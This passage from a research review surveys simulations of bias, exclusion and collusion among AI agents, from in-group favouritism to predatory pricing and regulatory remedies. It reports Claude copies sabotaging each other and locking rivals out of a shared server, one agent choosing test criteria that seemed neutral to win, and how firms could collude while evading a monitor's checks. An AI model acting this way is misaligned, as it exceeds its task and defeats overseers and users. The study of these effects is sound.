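Learners with recurrent networks discriminated less in the last race than in the first, while the others discriminated more. But no type of learner reliably ignored colour after training in a biased community, not even V-MPO with an LSTM and eight races. Learners from the most biased communities scored close to the maximum. Their behaviour was closest to the first row of the model, even though the badges gave them the information they needed to do better.

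The index can also miss discrimination. A learner that rowed all 50 races with purple cooperators would score 50 + 0 − 50 − 0 = 0, even though it passed over every good teal partner. The figures may therefore understate how often learners passed over suitable partners of the wrong colour.

The index rose roughly in proportion to the bias in the learners' training. In theory, a learner that maximises its reward should fully exploit even a weak link between colour and behaviour, so a small reduction in bias would change nothing. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the index varied with the bias because each episode drew only five bots from the community, which made colour an unreliable guide when the link was weak.

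The bots' behaviour never changed, so none of them could give up paddling after repeated rejection. The experiment therefore covers only half of the loop that makes discrimination self-sustaining in the bargaining model. It also had only one learner of each colour for each combination of architecture, community and number of races, so differences between individual learners may be due to chance.

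### Conventions that no single agent prefers

Language models bring habits from their training data, which is a reason to test each model for bias before releasing it into a group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) found that such a test can miss biases that appear only when agents interact.

One experiment used the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five encounters but isn't told that it belongs to a larger population. Groups of 24 copies of a model still agreed on one letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested. The groups settled on some letters far more often than others.

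This happened even when individual agents had no initial preference. In one test, Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose M over Q 50.8% of the time, too close to half to count as a bias. In their second encounter, their choices were still balanced on average. By the third, the average for M had reached 56.3%, because the model reacted differently to mirror-image histories. Agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M in 85% of cases, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45%. As more agents used M, choosing it led to more matches, which made it more popular still.

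In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), Passaro, Flint and colleagues used word pairs from a stereotype benchmark, such as "he" and "she" or "Black" and "White", instead of harmless letters. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues had already recorded how likely each of four models was to choose either word after every possible history. Passaro and colleagues used those probabilities to simulate up to 100,000 agents. In populations of 10,000 GPT-4o agents, "she" won every run when any agent could meet any other, but "he" won 95% of runs when each agent had only four fixed neighbours. Such reversals occurred in only two of 42 combinations of model and word pair. The agents only chose words, so the results don't show that they would treat anybody differently.

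A group that has settled on a convention can still change it. Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that always used the other letter and measured what share of the population they had to make up to convert everyone else. The share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. With Llama 3, one committed agent in a population of 48 could overturn the weaker letter. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the weaker letter with no committed agents at all. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

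The threshold also depends on the committed agents' positions in the network. In the most uneven network that Passaro and colleagues tested, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents had the most connections, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest connections. A small, well-connected minority could therefore spread a discriminatory convention or get rid of one.

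### Do the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that these agents may not be forming conventions. Research on coordination games is probably in their training data, so they could be reproducing its results. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the setup resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat its choice after a match. Fewer predicted that the whole group would converge.

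Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, asked models whether they were playing against one opponent or a population. The models always answered that they had one opponent. If the agents had stuck to their first successful letter, as the models recommended, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. Recognising the game also doesn't tell an agent whether to choose Q or M.

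The objection is strongest against the finding that the agents converge. In the early rounds, Llama 3.1 agents repeated a successful letter 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. A program of a few lines could follow the same rule, so agreement among the agents isn't evidence of sophisticated social behaviour. But Barrie and Törnberg's argument doesn't explain why a group of individually unbiased agents favours one letter, or why the number of committed agents needed to change the convention differs so much between models. A discriminatory convention would also do much the same harm to anyone it disadvantages whether the agents had invented it or remembered it.

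### When language models favour their own group

Psychologists study group bias by dividing people into arbitrary groups and asking them to split money or points between a member of their own group and an outsider. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) adapted this method to 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Most of the simulated societies had eight agents, divided into two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent split ten points between one member of each group, and the agents involved could see the result. Chen then gave each agent a series of separate decisions, changing one detail at a time.

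In one version, the agent had to give away all ten points. In the other, it could keep some, so giving points away left it with fewer. The table shows the points given to the agent's own group minus those given to the other group, which can range from −10 to 10. The third column of figures shows how much ten rounds of real interaction added to the effect of the label. The last two columns come from scripted histories, with group labels hidden when the agent chose.

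| Model | Label alone, giving is free | Label alone, giving is costly | Added by history, giving is costly | Script: each group favours itself | Script: own group favours the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 | 5.97 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 | 8.96 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 5.61 | −6.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 | 7.21 | −5.44 |
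| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 5.74 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.83 | −3.23 |

A label alone produced strong favouritism in many models, but mostly when agents could not keep points for themselves. When they could, what they had seen others do mattered more. GPT-5.6 Terra's label and history effects add up to 10, which means it gave everything to its own group. Thirteen of the 15 OpenAI models extended the favouritism to newcomers, judging them only by their label.

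The scripted histories suggest that the agents copy what they see. When everyone in the script split points evenly, favouritism almost disappeared. When an agent's own group favoured the other side, the agent did too. This also explains why Astra showed no bias in live groups but plenty after a biased script. Its live groups started with even splits, so its members never saw favouritism to copy. In most other groups, a small preference triggered by the labels could become what everyone imitated, much as a few high demands did in the bargaining model. Opus 5.5 is the exception. It copied generosity toward outsiders but mostly did not copy favouritism toward its own group.

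Chen argues that these reversals also answer the data-leakage objection, because an agent reciting textbook findings would favour its own group whatever it had seen. The reversals do make simple recitation unlikely, but models may also have learned from their training data to follow the norms around them.

A good personal reputation can override a group label. Chen scripted a history in which each group favoured itself, but one member of the agent's group had been stingy toward it and one outsider had been generous. With labels hidden, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest still preferred the stingy member of their own group. Showing the labels again moved two mid-sized models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, slightly back toward their own group. Reputation therefore protects outsiders best when the agents are capable and have already met them, and it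 can't protect newcomers, who have no record yet.

The groups were also stable. In a variation with three groups of unequal wealth, agents received 2,304 free offers to change groups and keep their wealth. Agents running eight of the 15 models never accepted, and those running six others accepted at most 10% of the time. Most said they stayed because their fellow members had supported them in return. They weren't loyal to the label itself, since in scripted futures where agents had moved, those running 14 of the 15 models favoured strangers from the new group over strangers from the old one.

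The size of these effects depends on the prompt. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the history effect for GPT-4.1 mini, which fell from 3.77 to −0.10, so Chen limits the strong version of her claim to nine stronger OpenAI models. Each result comes from at most eight societies per model.

### When the other side is human

If AI agents favour their own group, they might come to treat people as outsiders. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* with 64 agents that divided points by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. Low-numbered columns favoured the agent's own group, and column 7 was neutral. In one version of the table, column 7 gave each recipient 12 points, while column 4 gave 15 to the member of the agent's own group and 9 to the outsider.

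| Cost of favouritism to the outsider | Other group is AI agents | Other group is human |
|---|---|---|
| About twice the insider's gain | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal to the insider's gain | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half the insider's gain | 2.84 | 6.95 |

Agents favoured their own group when the outsiders were other AI agents, even when this hurt the outsider more than it helped the insider. The bias disappeared when the prompt described the other group as human. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a norm of treating people fairly that the models learned in training. They also found that the bias can return when an agent is unsure whether its counterpart is human.

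However, the agents had nothing of their own to lose, the same condition that inflated the effect of labels in Chen's experiments. The study therefore shows that the word "human" can stop favouritism in such a task, but not how agents would behave if being fair to people left them worse off.

Group labels also influence whom agents believe. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong one. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label and 17.4% when the peers were labelled as AI assistants like themselves. The rate for peers labelled as human was 11.8%, not significantly different from the rate without labels. It dropped to 4.2% for peers labelled as members of an arbitrary group of another colour and to 6.9% for those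 labelled as coming from another model family.

Ignoring outsiders helped in these cases because the outsiders were wrong. But a single correct outsider could increase errors. When six or so peers from the model's own group were wrong and an outsider was right, the error rate averaged 21.4% across the different ways of dividing the groups, compared with 16.7% when no one disagreed. A company that adds a second vendor's model to catch mistakes could therefore make its own agents more likely to stick to them. The risk seems smaller for models that reason before answering. When Soffer and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, a wrong majority from the model's own group swayed it only 8.1% of the time, not significantly more than the 6.7% for peers without labels.

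## Exclusion from markets and shared resources

Exclusion denies outsiders a deal, whereas an agent that favours its own group may still deal with them on worse terms. Simulated agents exclude each other by disabling rivals, giving their business to a few partners, or pricing so low that rivals have to leave the market. Researchers have studied this kind of pricing far less than collusion.

### Taking a resource by force

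In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) placed two deep Q-networks in a grid world called Gathering. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and a new apple appears in the same place after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, so its only use is to leave the shooter alone with the apples.

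After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit kept the rival away for a long time. They had no reason to fire when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them. Patient agents fired more than short-sighted ones, because the benefit comes only after the rival is gone. Agents with larger networks also fired more. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples.

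They then used simulations to fill in a payoff table for peaceful and aggressive strategies. When individual and joint interests conflicted, the game was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each still gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent that meets an aggressive one gets none.

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) simulated 12 agents picking from a shared supply of apples that they could destroy. At each step, a picked apple has a 10% chance of growing back if more than four others remain nearby, a 1% chance if one or two remain, and no chance if none do. If the agents pick a patch clean, it stays empty until the episode ends.

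The researchers tracked four measures. Efficiency is the average reward. Peace is the average number of agents still in play. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect apples, which in an episode of 1,000 steps would be about 500 for a steady harvest and 100 if they used up everything evenly over the first 200 steps. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, which for N agents with incomes x is

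Gini = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2 × N × total income).

If four agents collect 70, 10, 10 and 10 apples, the differences between them add up to 360, counting each pair twice, and the Gini coefficient is 360 / (2 × 4 × 100) = 0.45. The coefficient is 0 when all incomes are equal and 0.75 when one of the four agents takes everything.

For about 900 episodes, the agents were clumsy and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became so good at harvesting that they wiped out the stock, and at the worst point they collected less than half as much as they had by moving at random. The harvest recovered from about episode 1,500 because the agents had learned to remove each other with a beam, which left fewer agents picking at any time and let the apples grow back. Efficiency eventually rose slightly above its original level, while peace declined. When the researchers disabled the beam,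 the agents kept depleting the stock.

Gathering has no such benefit, because its apples return on a fixed schedule however many agents are picking. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which reuses the game with strategies written by language models, notes that attacks there waste time and lower total welfare.

When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the 12 agents, it took over a small territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others, which generally depleted the rest of the map. When all 12 could fire, regions with a single entrance were easy to guard and produced more inequality than regions with several entrances or a map without interior walls. The first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the apples for a long time. Its lead eventually faded if all the regions were equally rich, but the other agents never caught up if one region was richer.

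In the trained population, firing earned an agent more reward than not firing, whatever the others did, so everyone firing is the Nash equilibrium of that choice. The average reward was highest when seven agents did not fire. Some exclusion therefore helped the group, and a researcher who measured only efficiency would have missed which agents it harmed.

Agents can also deny each other a resource without attacking anyone. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with automated requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million and accepted 117 jobs. Nobody gained from shutting the others out, as in the period when the harvesters destroyed their own stock.

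### Three instructions for one server

In another Anthropic experiment, from August 2026, three copies of the same Claude model were each told to rewrite a program on a shared server in a different programming language, so they could not all succeed. None of them knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. Anthropic sorted the episodes into four types by outcome. Some ended by force, when one agent locked the others out of the server. Some ended in passivity, when all but one agent gave up. Others ended in a truce, when all three agents agreed on a solution, such as standing down and asking a human to decide. The rest never settled.

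With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic doesn't attribute the difference simply to greater capability, because Mythos-class models often temporarily locked other agents out before making peace.

An agent that has been locked out cannot get back in, however much it would gain from returning. A lockout, unlike a cartel, therefore lasts without its victim's consent or any continuing threat.

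A truce can also favour one side. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to test which version of the program performed best and let the winner keep the server. The agent working in Rust expected to do well in this test and looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others. The other agents lost and gave up their own instructions. This was more orderly than a lockout, but none of the three users had agreed to decide the matter by performance.

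These results come from copies of one model with goals that ruled out sharing. They show how agents handle a direct conflict but don't measure how often such conflicts would arise in ordinary deployments.

### How concentrated is the trade?

An agent can be shut out of a market simply because nobody chooses it. The Gini coefficient of sales or completed jobs can help detect this, as can the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares, which Lin and colleagues used to study market division.

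| Units sold by each seller | Gini | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50, 50 (the other two have left) | 0 | 0.50 |

The HHI is slightly higher in the second row than in the third, although every seller in the second row still has some customers. The Gini coefficient has a different weakness. It falls from 0.50 to 0 between the third and fourth rows, although trade is the same in both, because the fourth row leaves out the sellers with no customers. To detect exclusion, a researcher has to keep counting the participants that left.

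*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) measured concentration in a labour market for 25 language-model agents. Five models each supplied five specialists, in coding, data science, data querying, documents and finance, and web and media. Agents could not do their own tasks, so they posted them for others to bid on. The agent that posted a task chose a bid by price, reputation and proposed approach, inspected the work, and paid between half and all of the agreed price. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and added a copy of the wealthiest.

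Over 24 rounds, more pairs of agents traded with each other and the market became less concentrated. Some models came to work mainly as contractors and others mainly as clients. Agents hired those who had hired them far more often than they would have by chance. The Gini coefficient for wealth was 0.33, compared with 0.42 when each agent did its own tasks. Removing the poorest agents may explain some of that gap, if the calculation covers only the agents that remained.

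When Liu and colleagues told agents which model their counterparts used, trade between different models collapsed. This was the largest effect of any change they tested. Each agent had 24 possible partners, 20 of which used a different model, so random choice would pair different models 83% of the time. Agents that hired only their own model had one specialist to choose from in each of the other four skills, instead of five, and none in their own skill. Restricting their choice in this way did not improve the quality of work or agents' wealth overall.

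Every model started with five agents, so none was left without partners. If a model had only one agent in the market, the same preference could shut that agent out completely.

### Selection on quality, or on speed?

Concentration is harmless if buyers have found the best sellers. A researcher can test whether they have by holding quality constant and changing only the feature that might be causing exclusion. *Diagon* did this by revealing the models' identities, which left the agents' skills unchanged.

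Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, similarly tested whether the order in which buyers encounter businesses affects which one they choose. In their simulation, customers' agents search for a restaurant or contractor, exchange messages with businesses' agents, receive offers and pay for one. When a search returned three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. The small model Qwen3-4B chose the third business listed in 57% of restaurant searches and 67% of contractor searches.

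The order in which offers arrived mattered much more. Agents accepted the first offer in 60–100% of cases and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, but in the contractor market GPT-4.1 accepted the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%, only a 4.5-fold difference.

If the offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing by accepting the first, so these rates alone don't prove that agents would pass over a better offer that came later. A second experiment gives more reason for concern, because customers' total gains fell when Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100. The drop was 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that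 longer lists lead agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and to accept their poor offers because those arrive first.

Whether this excludes anyone in the long run depends on whether the same business always answers first. Suppose three equally good businesses compete for GPT-4.1 customers, and the second offer wins the remaining 26.7% of sales. If the same business is always fastest, the HHI is 0.45. If the three are equally likely to be first, each ends up with a third of the sales and the HHI is 0.33, however strongly customers favour the first offer. The simulated market doesn't change over time, so it can't show whether slower businesses would speed up or close.

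The reverse test would be to improve the offer of a seller that nobody chooses. If buyers then choose it, they were selecting on quality before. If they still don't, because they never contact it or have already paid someone else, the market is excluding it.

Removing unsuccessful agents doesn't reliably improve quality either. When Liu and colleagues replaced three agents every three rounds, six times the normal rate, the quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell sharply.

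### Pricing a rival out

Predatory pricing means giving up profit to drive a rival out of the market, then recovering the loss once the rival has gone. In *Algorithmic Predation*, Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler (2025) write that many studies cover algorithmic collusion but almost no work covers predation by algorithms. They tested whether reinforcement learners would discover predatory pricing.

Three firms sell the same good for four rounds, and each starts with a demand of 1. A firm with demand D that charges p sells D − p units. In the next round, its demand rises by the amount its price was below the average, or falls by the amount it was above. A firm whose demand drops below its unit cost leaves the market permanently, and the remaining firms take over its customers.

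Suppose firm A has a cost of 0.51 and its two rivals have a cost of 0.80. For two rounds, A charges 0.52 and the rivals charge 0.85, so the average price is 0.74. The rivals' demand falls from 1 to 0.89 and then to 0.78, which is below their cost, so both leave. A earns only 0.005 and 0.007 in those rounds, when it could have earned 0.060 in the first round alone by charging 0.755. But its demand grows to 1.44, so it can earn 0.216 in the third round by charging 0.975, even before it takes over its rivals' customers. A never sells below cost, so a test that checks only for below-cost prices would miss the strategy.

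Pieroth and colleagues trained the firms in 1,200 runs, using two learning algorithms and 60 different costs for A. When A had a large cost advantage, it drove out both rivals, and with a smaller advantage it drove out one. When costs were similar, all three firms survived. When A's cost was high enough, its rivals drove it out.

The researchers then searched for a better reply for each firm and found no gain above 0.032. Where A had the advantage, a better reply raised its profit by at most about 5%, but the weaker firms could sometimes earn about twice as much as they did with the strategy they had learned. Pieroth and colleagues attribute this to the weaker firms' tiny profits, but these firms may not have learned to defend themselves as well as they could.

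Predation depends on fewer market conditions than collusion does. Collusion should break down when everyone knows which round is last, but predation worked in a game known to last four rounds because a rival that has left can't return. Hiding demand information from the firms made no significant difference, since a firm can follow a planned series of prices without watching its rivals.

To separate predation from ordinary competition, Pieroth and colleagues compare each firm's profits with those in an equilibrium where nobody can leave. Their measure is

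predatory incentive = extra profit after a rival leaves − profit given up before it leaves.

For example, if a firm gives up 0.04 in each of two rounds and then gains 0.12 in each of the next two, its score is 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16. A positive score shows that the rival's departure was profitable for the firm, but not who caused it. In runs where A drove out one of its two rivals, the other rival could also score above zero just by surviving.

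Those runs also show that exclusion doesn't always depend on quality. In one run, A had costs of 0.51 and its two rivals each had costs of 0.80. A pushed out one rival by the third round, though the other was no more efficient, and the two remaining firms then raised their prices.

Customers sometimes gained overall, because the early price cuts outweighed the later increases. Total welfare could also rise when inefficient firms left. These findings depend heavily on the limit of four rounds, which Pieroth and colleagues chose because the computation needed to check an equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of rounds. A surviving firm that could keep its prices high for years would have much longer to recover its losses at customers' expense. The model also rules out new competitors, which high prices would normally attract.

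A market of firms run by language models can become a monopoly without any firm planning it. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), five firms sell the same good to 50 customers for up to 365 simulated days. Each firm starts with 500 in cash and pays 1 per unit plus 2 per day in overheads. Firms run by Gemini 3 Flash undercut each other until they were selling below cost. On average, 87% of the firms went bankrupt, and the surviving monopolist charged 3.42 times the unit cost. In markets that remained stable, prices settled at 1.45 to 2.69 times cost.

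Predation would produce this result, but so would a price war among firms that don't look ahead. Even a price equal to unit cost would bankrupt every firm after 250 days, because it would leave nothing to pay the overheads. To tell the two apart, a researcher could end the simulation as soon as only one firm remained. A predator would then have no reason to cut its price below cost, while a firm that undercuts out of habit would still do so.

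*Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (2024) reports a "dumping strategy" among learning firms that compete with simpler, rule-based ones. In competitive markets with only one or two learning firms, those firms kept their prices just below everyone else's. With three or more, they charged about the market price instead. Slight undercutting is ordinary competition unless rivals leave and prices then rise, so this is weak evidence of predatory pricing.

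### Keeping newcomers out

Entry deterrence means persuading a potential competitor to stay out of a market, usually by threatening to charge low prices. The threat is hard to make credible. Suppose a third seller, with fixed costs of 0.10 per round, considers joining the two-seller market from the pricing studies. If all three charged the competitive price of 1.37, each would earn 0.120 before fixed costs, so entry would be profitable. If the newcomer expected the two established sellers to charge 1.20 instead, it would stay out, because it could earn at most about 0.075. But once it had entered, the established sellers would also earn only about 0.075 each at that price. They would do better to charge 1.37, unless a reputation for toughness would keep other competitors away later.

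Learning agents might develop such a reputation, but the pricing experiments give them little chance to. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the third seller entered and left at random, regardless of the other sellers' prices, so the other sellers could not deter it. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) still lists learning in markets with entry and exit as future work, and *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) describes market dominance and competitive entry as largely unexplored in marketplaces for AI agents.

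Exclusive dealing, in which a supplier or customer agrees not to trade with a firm's rivals, seems to have been studied even less. The closest example is from Vending-Bench Arena, a business simulation in which Claude Opus 5 tried to become its rivals' wholesaler, but that was a single incident. A proper test would let agents offer exclusive contracts in some runs but not in others, then check whether an equally good newcomer could still find a supplier.

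## Testing remedies inside the simulation

A simulation lets researchers try a remedy before anyone applies it to a real market. They run the same agents in the same market with and without one new rule and compare the results. In one such test, researchers removed a message limit that had kept AI reviewers from sharing their work logs. The right remedy depends on why prices are high, so a remedy's failure can also show that researchers misdiagnosed the cause.

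When agents learn, the researcher has to keep the learning method the same but train new sellers under the new rule, because Q-learners trained under the old rule have learned prices that suit it. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) does this for a platform that decides which sellers its customers can see. Two Q-learners adapt to each display rule the platform might use before the researcher judges the outcome.

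The researcher must also check whether the remedy has replaced one harm with another. Hiding the more expensive seller can push prices down, but it leaves customers with less choice. Under the demand formula of the two-seller market, losing one of two equally priced products hurts customers as much as raising both prices by μ × ln 2, or 0.173. If both sellers were charging the monopoly price of 1.925, hiding one would help customers only if the other then charged less than 1.752.

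### Steering customers to cheaper sellers

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied platforms that give more exposure to sellers who cut their prices. They proved that such rules can greatly benefit customers even if sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. But when they simulated sellers as Q-learning algorithms, simple versions of these rules were not always enough, and the gains could depend on rules that consider past behaviour and treat sellers unequally.

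Sellers can get around a simple rule by taking turns. Suppose the platform shows only the cheapest seller. A seller alone on the page earns the most, 0.552, at a price of about 1.80. Two sellers who alternate in that position each average 0.276 per round, more than the 0.223 they would earn by competing without the rule. Customers' gain from trade is then 0.291, even less than the 0.327 they get when both products are shown at the monopoly price.

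Johnson and colleagues explain that rules which take the past into account lower prices by disrupting this rotation. For example, a platform could keep showing one seller until its rival clearly undercuts the price that won the seller its position. Each handover would then require a lower price.

A platform can also use a computer to search for a good rule. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022) treats the platform as a leader that commits to a rule before Q-learning sellers adapt to it, and looks for the rule that leaves customers best off after they adapt. In *Stackelberg POMDP*, the rule can depend on sellers' prices but not on their costs. A price of 1.60 could include a large markup or almost none, and the same rule has to work in both cases.

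### Warnings, damages and a new competitor

Garra tested three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers, using both of Fish and colleagues' prompts. The first prompt tells agents not to undermine profitability, and the second points out that sellers who undercut their rivals sell more. Garra ran each combination of prompt and remedy seven times, for 300 rounds each time, and the table gives averages for the last 50 rounds.

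| Remedy | First prompt: price, price index | Second prompt: price, price index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730, 0.57 | 1.398, −0.17 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.582, 0.24 | 1.453, −0.04 |
| Damages | 1.508, 0.08 | 1.432, −0.09 |
| Random third seller | 1.325, −0.37 | 1.290, −0.57 |

The warning tells agents that an antitrust regulator is monitoring the market and that sustained high prices may bring penalties. It more than halved the index with the first prompt, though six of seven runs still ended above the competitive price. With the second prompt, prices were already below the competitive price, and the warning seems to have raised them slightly.

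The warning may have changed prices without changing how often agents wrote about price wars in their plans. Garra also reports that the warning reduced the number of sentences about price wars from 1,610 to 503, but the larger count apparently comes from 42 runs and the smaller one from 14. If so, the plans contained about 38 such sentences per run without the warning and 36 with it.

The damages grow with a seller's overcharge, which is the number of units sold times the amount by which the price exceeds 1.473. Each round, the simulated regulator adds 15% of the overcharge to a running total, which otherwise shrinks by 10% per round. The regulator then deducts part of the total from the seller's profit, from 2% when prices are competitive to 66% when they have stayed at the monopoly level for 25 rounds. The agents see only the reduced profit, and Garra found no clear sign in their plans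 that they had noticed a regulator.

By these formulas, damages cut each seller's profit at the monopoly price from 0.337 to 0.174, less than the 0.223 each would earn by competing. But moderate collusion would still be more profitable than competing, since each seller would keep 0.269 at a price of 1.65. Prices dropped to 1.508, so these agents did not find or sustain the more profitable price, but better agents might.

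The third seller picks a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 every round. It lowers the competitive price to about 1.39. Both language-model sellers charged less than that, so each could have earned more by raising its price. Garra cautions that such low prices may reflect excessive pressure instead of a return to normal competition. The remedy also requires someone to run a real business in the market.

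Penalties can reduce collusion among Q-learners too. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) simulates two platforms that each set one price for buyers and another for sellers. Idowu and colleagues report that a penalty for prices above the market average reduced collusion sharply, and almost to zero when the penalty was large. This penalty wouldn't affect two platforms already charging the same high price, so it presumably works by punishing whichever platform raises its price first.

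### A written ban against monitoring and fines

*Institutional AI* compares a written ban with active enforcement in Lin and colleagues' quantity-setting market, where two firms can each make two products. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, with both using the same model or each using a different one. Each of the six pairings ran 15 times under each of three regimes.

In the first regime, firms simply maximised profit. In the second, their prompt also prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production. In the third, a program checked the public data every round for four signs of collusion: simultaneous changes in output, nearly identical quantities, high market concentration and specialisation in one product. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and suspended it as a last resort. A firm could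 regain good standing by behaving well for a few rounds. Each round, every firm received a notice with its status and advice on how to regain good standing.

The main outcome is a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far concentration and specialisation exceed their levels in the single-round Nash equilibrium.

| Firms | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
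|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The ban had almost no effect on average. Monitoring and fines lowered the score for every combination and reduced the share of runs with severe collusion from 50% to 5.6%.

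A fine deters collusion if its size times the chance of incurring it is at least the gain from colluding. Dividing the market completely earns each firm 1,800 per round, 356 more than competing. The lowest fine is 35% of 1,800, or 630, so it deters a firm that expects to be caught at least 57% of the time. At the highest rate, a 20% chance of being caught is enough. In practice, deterrence was far from complete. At least one warning or penalty occurred in 81 of the 90 monitored runs, and the program imposed 427 fines in total.

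The score measures two of the things that the program monitors, and under the notices, firms should diversify to avoid both. A firm could follow that advice and still hold back output. Suppose each firm makes 35 units of its cheaper product and 25 of the other. The total for each product is 60 and the price is 70, the same as if the firms had divided the market. Each firm earns 1,550, which is 7% more than under competition, but the collusion score is 0 because the firms are less specialised than in the Nash equilibrium.

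The published results don't rule this out. Firms' total profit was 16% lower with monitoring than without any rule, but the fines account for part of that drop, and the main comparison includes no prices. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice. It would help to add a control group that receives the notices without the fines, and to measure customers' gains.

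Suspending one firm in a two-firm market leaves the other as a monopolist. In this market, a monopolist would charge more than 70 for both products, compared with 63.3 under competition. The program suspended firms only 12 times, but a stricter version could harm the customers it is meant to protect.

### Seven rules for a barter market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) examines cheating between trading partners rather than collusion against customers. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produce one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gain 3 from each unit they consume of the other two. They have to barter, and an agent can take its partner's goods without delivering its own. The agents can exchange messages, and their prompt says they have no obligation to cooperate.

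At round 51, the researchers added four programs that always cheat, which they call trolls. They raised the total to eight at round 101 and 16 at round 151. The table shows the average gain per honest agent, meaning every agent except the trolls.

| Rule | How it works | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out trades that agents hand over to it | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
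| Rewiring | Agents can drop trading partners and ask for new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | A program monitors, fines and suspends agents | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None | Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A party that breaks a signed contract pays 6 | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | Filing costs 1, and a guilty agent pays 5 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
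| Paid punishment | An agent pays 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

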